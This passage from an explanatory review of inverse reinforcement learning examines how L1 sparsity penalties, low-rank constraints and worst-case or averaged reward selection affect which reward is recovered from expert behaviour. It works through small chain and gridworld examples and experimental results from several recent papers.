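| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.674 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |

With estimated probabilities, requiring an exact fit would produce far too many changes. On this grid, a fixed reward over two consecutive steps has to satisfy 125 equations with only 50 unknowns, so even tiny errors would usually rule it out. Shehab and colleagues therefore allow each log-probability to differ from its estimate by up to

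ε/(π̂ − ε), with ε = √(ln(2/(1 − δ))/(2n)).

Here π̂ is the estimated probability of the action, n is the number of times the expert was in that state at that step, and δ is the confidence level, set to 0.9999.

If visits are spread evenly, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits to each square at each step. For an action with probability 0.2, the allowed error is then about 0.14. The smallest changes in the true reward added at most 0.1 to any entry, so a fixed reward can often fit the behaviour before and after such a change. With 8 million trajectories, the allowed error falls to about 0.02, and all five changes become detectable.

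The method can therefore undercount changes but not overcount them, provided the true probabilities lie within the tolerances. The true reward is then one of the candidates, so the method can't find more than five changes, and in the experiments it never did. An observer who finds one change can conclude that there was at least one, but not that the expert's preferences were otherwise stable.

The datasets are also larger than most real experts could realistically provide. Even the smallest contains 10 million actions on a grid of 25 squares.

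### Rewards that share few features

An agent's preferences may instead change gradually, as when it becomes thirstier. The reward then differs at every step, but each step's reward may be a weighted sum of the same few features. Learning the features and weights together is a nonconvex problem because the reward depends on their product.

Shehab and colleagues avoid this by minimising the nuclear norm of the reward matrix, which keeps its rank low and so limits the number of features. In the three-state chain, the rewards (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1) at successive steps form a matrix of rank 2, since each is a weighted sum of a reward for state 3 and a penalty for state 1.

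Rewards can have low rank even if every state is rewarded or the reward changes often. The rewards (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) form a matrix of rank 1 with no zero entries, and two features with constantly varying weights can change the reward at every step. Rewards that change rarely can also have high rank. In the previous experiment, six random rewards would usually need six features despite only five changes. An observer has to decide whether low rank, few rewarded states or few changes best suits the expert.

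In the second experiment, the features marked a home square and a water square, and their weights followed a random walk. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards from the exact policy on the open grid, then computed the best policy for each reward on two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had "sticky" squares where actions failed to move the agent 80% of the time. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from the true reward's optimal policy, so values closer to zero are better.

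| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Best policy for the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Best policy from dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Best policy from maximum entropy with a fixed reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Expert's old policy, copied unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

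The last row shows how much an observer gains by learning a reward instead of copying behaviour. The low-rank reward closes 94% of the gap between copying and the true reward on the grid with barriers, and 73% on the sticky grid. On the grid with barriers, both earlier methods do worse than copying.

On the old grid, every choice of ν gives a reward that explains the behaviour equally well. But the term γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] depends on that grid's transitions. When the transitions change, the terms in ν no longer cancel, and different choices of ν can lead to different policies.

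Of the earlier methods, the maximum-entropy method received the true features but could learn only one fixed reward, although the expert's preferences kept changing. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning correctly assumed that the weights followed a random walk. The table gives one score for each policy and grid, with no measure of variation, so it doesn't show how reliably the low-rank method would outperform the earlier methods with other rewards.

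### Sharing structure across experts

The same idea can apply to many experts instead of many time steps. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) covers people with different rewards in the same environment, such as commuters who differ in how they value speed, cost and crowding. The matrix has one row per person, but it contains the log-odds of each action relative to a reference action instead of the rewards.

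If this matrix has low rank, one person's choices can help fill gaps in another's record. Suppose it has rank 1, and Ann's log-odds of going right are 1 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. If Ben's are 2 in the first state, they must be 1 in the second, even if nobody has seen him there. More generally, to fill all the gaps, the people observed in each state must together reveal all the shared patterns.

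The method penalises the squared sizes of the shared patterns and of each person's weights on them, which is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. With k patterns and N people, it needs only k of the slow calculations that turn choices into rewards, instead of N. This shortcut ignores a term that makes each person's probabilities sum to 1, but Tran and colleagues found that this had little or no effect on the recovered rewards. Computing time grew as N^0.21, so doubling the number of people added about 16%. With 128 people, the method was up to 13 times as fast as fitting each person separately.

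This is weaker evidence for simple rewards than it may appear. Tran and colleagues note that low-rank rewards don't guarantee low-rank log-odds, because planning is nonlinear. Low rank also doesn't determine which reward explains a person's choices. To identify that reward, the method assumes that the observer knows a weighted average of the rewards for the available actions in every state, for example that one reference action always earns zero. The observer can't test this assumption using the recorded behaviour. Shehab and colleagues instead use low rank itself to choose among the rewards that fit.

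## What the penalty rules out and what it lets through

A constant reward makes no action better than any other, so its summed margin is zero, but the penalty still subtracts λ times its L1 norm from the objective. On the three-state chain with λ = 2.5, the objective is −37.5 for the reward (5, 5, 5) and 0 for the zero reward. Any positive λ therefore rules out every constant reward except zero, and a λ below λ0 rules out zero as well.

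The penalty also removes constant offsets from other rewards. Adding the same number to every state's reward doesn't change the margins, so among shifted versions of a reward, the program selects the one with the smallest L1 norm. That version has a median of zero, as in the hard-margin program. The bound Rmax can prevent this shift. For λ below 1, the chain's solution is (−1, −1, 1), with a median of −1, because shifting it to (0, 0, 2) would exceed the bound.

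Suppose the expert's true reward is −1 for every step spent outside state 3 and 0 for every step in it, or (−1, −1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 2. Adding 1 to every entry gives (0, 0, 1), which has a norm of 1, so the program replaces the negative rewards outside state 3 with a positive reward in it. On the chain, this doesn't change how policies rank, because the agent is always in some state, so adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

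Amin and Singh put rewards in a standard form for comparison by subtracting the smallest entry and then dividing by the range. The rewards (−1, −1, 0), (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) all have the standard form (0, 0, 1), while (−1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1).

### Episodes that can end

The shift can change the ranking of policies if the agent can end the episode and receives nothing afterwards. Adding a constant c to each step's reward then changes a policy's expected return by c times the expected discounted number of steps before the end, which depends on the policy. A positive shift favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. If all episodes last equally long, the ranking stays the same.

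Suppose the chain has a third action, quit, which ends the episode after the agent collects the reward for its current state. In state 1, under the step cost (−1, −1, 0), quitting gives a total of −1 and going right gives −1.5, so the agent quits. Under the shifted reward (0, 0, 1), quitting gives 0 and going right gives 0.5, so the agent goes right toward state 3.

Without discounting, shifting the reward by a constant can also remove the agent's incentive to arrive quickly. If the episode ends on arrival in state 3, each extra step adds another −1 under the step cost, but every route that eventually arrives earns exactly 1 under (0, 0, 1). The mountain-car reward of −1 per step has the same form. If an observer shifted it to zero and reused it in episodes that end at the top, the agent would have no incentive to climb.

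The observer can avoid this by adding the end of the episode as a state with reward fixed at zero and including quitting among the alternative actions. The constant then affects the margins. An expert who could quit but never does must expect at least zero from continuing, which rules out (−1, −1, 0) and every negative constant.

### Seeking and avoiding

Shehab and colleagues illustrate a different ambiguity with an agent that moves from place A to place B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. On the chain, these explanations are (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0). Both make the expert's policy optimal, and both have the same penalty because each has one nonzero entry of size 1. The summed margin therefore determines which one the program returns. It is 3 for (0, 0, 1) and 2 for (−1, 0, 0), so the program returns (0, 0, 1) at λ = 2.5.

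This preference comes from the layout of the chain. Visit effects always sum to zero, so when the expert's paths converge on one state, that state gains as many visits as all the others lose combined, and a reward for seeking that state has the largest margin. When the paths lead away from one state towards many, as in the earlier example with one shared danger and three safe states, a reward for avoiding that state has the largest margin. In both layouts, the expert's motive could be to seek or to avoid.

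The difference matters when the layout changes. Suppose going right from state 2 now leaves the agent in place, going right from state 1 leads straight to state 3, and all other moves are as before. An agent in state 2 can then reach state 3 only by passing through state 1. The table compares staying in state 2 forever with making that trip.

| Reward | When the program returns it | Value of staying | Value of going | Better choice |
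|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0 ≤ λ < 1 | −2 | −1 | Go |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 < λ < 2 | 0 | 0 | Tied |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 < λ < 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Go |
| (−1, 0, 0) | Never | 0 | −0.5 | Stay |

If the expert was avoiding state 1 all along, staying is correct, and no value of λ leads to that answer.

### Rare hazards

An expert may avoid an action because of a small chance of disaster. Suppose going left on the original chain has a 1% chance of landing the agent in a pit instead of the usual place, and either action in the pit leads back to state 1. The visit effects for states 1, 2 and 3 hardly change, at about (−2.00, −0.99, 3.01), and the visit effect for the pit is −0.03. At λ = 2.5, the program returns a reward of 1 in state 3 and zero everywhere else, including the pit.

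The true reward could be −1,000 in the pit and 0 elsewhere. The expert would still always go right, because each left move would carry an expected loss of 10. This reward is as sparse as the program's answer, since both have only one nonzero entry. The program cannot recover the size of the loss because it receives only the policy, which would be the same for a loss of 1 or 1,000. The observer would have to penalise the pit at about a hundredth of the usual rate before the program might select it instead of state 3.

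Kim and colleagues offer some protection by requiring a positive gap δ between the optimal value and the value of every state-action pair that no demonstrator used. If one of the demonstrators is optimal, any policy that spends a tenth of its discounted time on unused pairs falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1δ. This discourages an agent from walking into the pit even though the observer knows nothing about it. The constraint also discourages harmless shortcuts that no demonstrator tried, and its guarantee applies only in the environment where the observer recorded the demonstrations.

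### Proxies for the goal

A proxy is a feature that rises and falls with the expert's real goal in the demonstrations but is not the goal. In the earlier example with two features, each unit of weight on position adds 5 to the summed margin, and each unit on the end marker for state 3 adds 3. If the expert cares only about the end marker, the program with λ between 3 and 5 keeps position, the proxy, and drops the marker. Position adds more to the margin because it takes larger values and changes with every step.

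If the chain gains a fourth state to the right of state 3 and the end marker stays where it was, the expert stops in state 3, but an agent rewarded for position continues to state 4. Dividing position by its original range of 2 would halve its effect to 2.5, and the penalty would then select the end marker. But the observer could not tell from the original chain that this scaling gave the better answer.

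Some proxies match the goal exactly, such as a lamp that is lit only in state 3. The program's objective value is then the same whether the weight goes on the lamp or the end marker, as with any pair of identical features.

### Actions that are only tied

The optimality constraints accept a reward under which the expert's action only ties with an alternative. Under the reward (−1, 0, 0), going left from state 3 is as good as staying there, so an agent could alternate between states 2 and 3 forever. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), this agent earns 0.33 from state 1 instead of the expert's 0.5.

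An agent that plans with a reward consistent with the expert's behavior can still lose all of the expert's return. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where the observer knows only that the expert's policy is optimal. A constant reward fits, but it makes every policy optimal, so an agent that plans with it may earn 0 where the expert earns H. If the observer instead picks a reward under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one, the agent copies the expert and loses nothing, whatever the true reward is. This guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same.

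The weight vectors (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) both have an L1 norm of 1, so the norm can't distinguish them. Only (0, 0, 1) makes the expert's action strictly best in every state, so requiring a positive margin in every state rules out (−1, 0, 0).

### The case for sparse rewards

One argument for sparse rewards is that people can understand them. Shehab and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, when they look for rewards that rarely change. A person can check a reward with one nonzero entry by asking the expert a single question.

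Sparsity also preserves one of the original reasons for inferring rewards. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's view that a reward is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. A policy lists one action for each state, and a reward with a different number in every state is no shorter. A reward with only three nonzero entries can be far shorter.

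The penalty also limits overfitting when there are many candidate features and few recordings, as the density-estimation results of Dudík and colleagues suggest. This is a good reason to use the penalty for predicting more behaviour of the same kind, but not for deciding which features the expert values.

Finally, some tasks do have few goals, as with the simulated snake chasing one reward at a time, and a preference for sparse rewards is then correct. But an experiment by Amin and Singh suggests that the penalty can fail even when the true reward is sparse. They placed a reward of 10 in one square of a 10×10 maze and rewards of 1 in five others, leaving 94 squares at zero. They gave the L1-penalised program the optimal policy for a single maze, and repeated this with 100 random mazes and ten values of λ from 0.05 to 10.

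Amin and Singh measured error as the largest difference between the recovered and true reward in any square. Even with the best maze and λ, the average error over 20 simulations was above 5. A guess of 10 in the right square and zero elsewhere would have had an error of 1, so the program often did worse than one that found the main goal and missed the other rewards. The error might have been lower if the measure had ignored harmless differences in scale or an added constant, and if they had searched for λ0 instead of using fixed values of λ.

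### The case against

The expert's real reward may consist of many small terms that matter a great deal in total. The penalty can discard them all because it applies to each term separately. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the summed margin per unit of weight and twenty others add 1 each. At λ = 2.5, the program keeps the first feature and drops the other twenty, although they could supply 20 of the 23 available units of margin. For a driver, the twenty might be small courtesies and comforts that are not the purpose of the trip.

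Secondary goals disappear in the same way. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. A reward on x alone explains this, but the agent may also place a smaller value on a square y and go through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. The sparse explanation omits y. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which no one could have predicted from a reward on x alone.

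Kim and colleagues go further and list "degenerate or sparse rewards" as the main problem with the set of rewards that fit. They worry that such rewards fail to separate what the demonstrators did from worse behaviour. Their example is a constant reward, which is degenerate but has no zeros. The sparse reward (−1, 0, 0) has the same fault, since it produces a tie, but (0, 0, 1) on the chain does not.

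Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, question whether simplicity is a good guide to an agent's reward. Without assuming that the agent is rational, they try to infer both the reward and the planner that turns it into behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. A zero reward, paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, is among the simplest pairs that fit any behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another pair that fits and is about as simple as the original. On the chain, the reversed pair would describe an expert who hates state 3 and always does what it likes least.

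Their argument concerns description length, but the L1 norm has the same limitation. The zero reward has the smallest norm, and (0, 0, −1) has the same norm as (0, 0, 1). The linear program rules out (0, 0, −1) only because its constraints assume a rational expert. If the expert has a systematic bias, such as always underestimating a delay, that assumption is wrong, and a sparser reward is no more likely to be right.

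### Choosing a reward for its intended use

An observer often wants a reward to answer a particular question, and Lazzati and Metelli make the choice depend on that question. They collect all the rewards that fit the evidence, then pick the answer whose largest possible error across these rewards is smallest. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, they find the highest and lowest differences that any fitting reward allows, answer with the midpoint, and report half the distance between them as the guaranteed maximum error.

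In one experiment, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Over five steps, she prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. The method estimates this preference without access to her values, from a total of six demonstrations and comparisons. Rewards that fit this evidence give answers anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Someone who relied on an arbitrary one of these rewards could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

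The range in this example includes zero, so the evidence does not even show which policy Alice prefers, and recovering a single reward would have hidden that uncertainty. The example has only one small road and three unknown numbers, so it can illustrate the method but gives little indication of how wide the range would be in practice.

The same calculation works on the altered chain. The value of going from state 2 through state 1, minus the value of staying, is

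0.5R1 − R2 + 0.5R3.

Among rewards between 0 and 1 that explain the original behaviour, this difference ranges from −0.5, at (0, 1, 1), to 0.75, at (0.5, 0, 1). The midpoint, 0.125, is off by at most 0.625, while the sparse reward (0, 0, 1) gives 0.5, which could be wrong by 1. The observer can find both ends of the range by solving two small linear programs, and so learn that the original demonstrations don't settle the decision.

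The best reward to plan with may even be one that doesn't fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two candidate rewards, one assigning the actions 1, 0 and 0.5 and the other 0, 1 and 0.5. Planning with either candidate risks a loss of 1 if the other is correct, while the third action loses at most 0.5. The safest reward to plan with is therefore one that makes the third action the only best one, which neither candidate nor any mixture of them does.

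A worst-case rule needs a limit on the size of rewards, because behaviour doesn't determine their scale. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, the same researchers note that the choice of limit may introduce a bias, and that worst-case rules can be too cautious. They prefer to plan with the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour. One common way of averaging treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. They find that this favours some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour, so they derive averages that avoid this bias.

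Averaging the rewards that fit can remove sparsity, as a simple version on the chain shows. If we ignore constants and treat all directions as equally likely, the average is proportional to about (−0.82, −0.30, 1.12). This reward has no zeros and combines avoiding state 1 with seeking state 3. On the altered chain, it makes going better than staying.

Among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy that the observer believes is clearly worse. The choice of starting states can decide whether this method gives a sparse answer. In an example on the original chain, the state rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, and the baseline always goes left. If every trip starts in state 1, then (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and every reward between them do equally well. If trips start equally often in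 all three states, (0, 0, 1) is the only best choice.

The main contribution is a way to identify rewards without an optimal demonstrator. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies a limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards. Several people who are each good at one thing can together identify the right rewards, even if none of them is close to optimal overall.

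This was tested on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method, one demonstrator | Feasible-set method, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, one demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
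|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more impressive because the demonstrators never get better individually. However, the maximum-entropy method ran with a fixed assumption about how noisy the demonstrators were, and tuning might have helped it. Also, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the scores are meaningful only because the comparison with a baseline rules out constant rewards.

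A second experiment avoids that weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%. Neither experiment used an L1 penalty. The penalty would have had no effect on the grid, because the candidate rewards there are non-negative and sum to 1.

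### Testing a recovered reward

An observer who has used the L1 penalty can look for the failures above with five tests:

1. **Plan again with the recovered reward.** Compute the margin in every state and look for zeros. Where actions tie, follow the tied action that the expert did not take, and see how far the agent strays. Agreement with the expert's actions is a weak test by itself, as on the 16×16 grid.
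2. **Change the dynamics.** For each decision the agent will face in its new environment, compute the highest and lowest advantage over all fitting rewards. If the range includes zero, the demonstrations don't settle the decision.
3. **Vary λ and the units.** On the altered chain, values of λ of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 lead to going, a tie and going. Doubling the feature for state 1 and setting λ to 3.5 leaves only the penalty on state 1, which leads to staying. Putting each result in Amin and Singh's standard form shows which of these rewards really differ.
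4. **Resample the demonstrations.** Draw recorded trips at random with replacement, refit the reward, and count how often each feature survives.
5. **Add behaviour from other environments.** Choose environments in which the remaining candidates predict different actions.

Resampling can show that a conclusion depends on a few unusual recordings, but it can't detect a bad choice of units. In the 25 noisy trips from the earlier section, avoiding state 1 was the last feature to survive without scaling, and it would be the last in more than 99.9% of resampled sets. After each feature was divided by its range, reaching state 3 was the last to survive, and it would be the last in about 97% of resampled sets. Both results look stable, but at most one of these features can be the expert's only goal.

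New environments provide evidence that the original recordings lack. Amin and Singh extend the penalised program to several environments by including the optimality constraints from all of them and using, for each state, the smallest margin across environments and alternative actions. Summing over environments instead would add terms for each new one.

Suppose the observer puts the chain's expert in the altered version and records what it does from every state. If the expert stays in state 2 and otherwise goes right, the combined visit effects are (−2, 1.5, 0.5), and for λ between 1.5 and 2 the program returns (−1, 0, 0). If the expert goes through state 1 to reach state 3, the effects are (−0.5, −1.5, 2), and the same λ gives (0, 0, 1). The expert's choice in one state therefore determines whether the recovered reward is for avoiding state 1 or for seeking state 3, which tuning λ on the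 original chain could not settle.

When experiments are expensive, Amin and Singh suggest choosing the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. If they can design any environment, they can recover the whole reward up to scale and a constant. They first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. Then, for each other state, they let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives that state's value.

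If an expert's true reward on the chain is (0, 0.5, 1), the gamble would balance at α = 0.5. It would balance at α = 1 for (0, 0, 1) and at α = 0 for (−1, 0, 0). Ten rounds of halving the interval would find α to within about 0.001, and each round can test every state at once.

Few observers have that much control, and they may not need it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer to new environments, even when the reward remains partly unidentified. Recording more of the expert's trips under nearly the same dynamics adds much less, no matter how many the observer collects.
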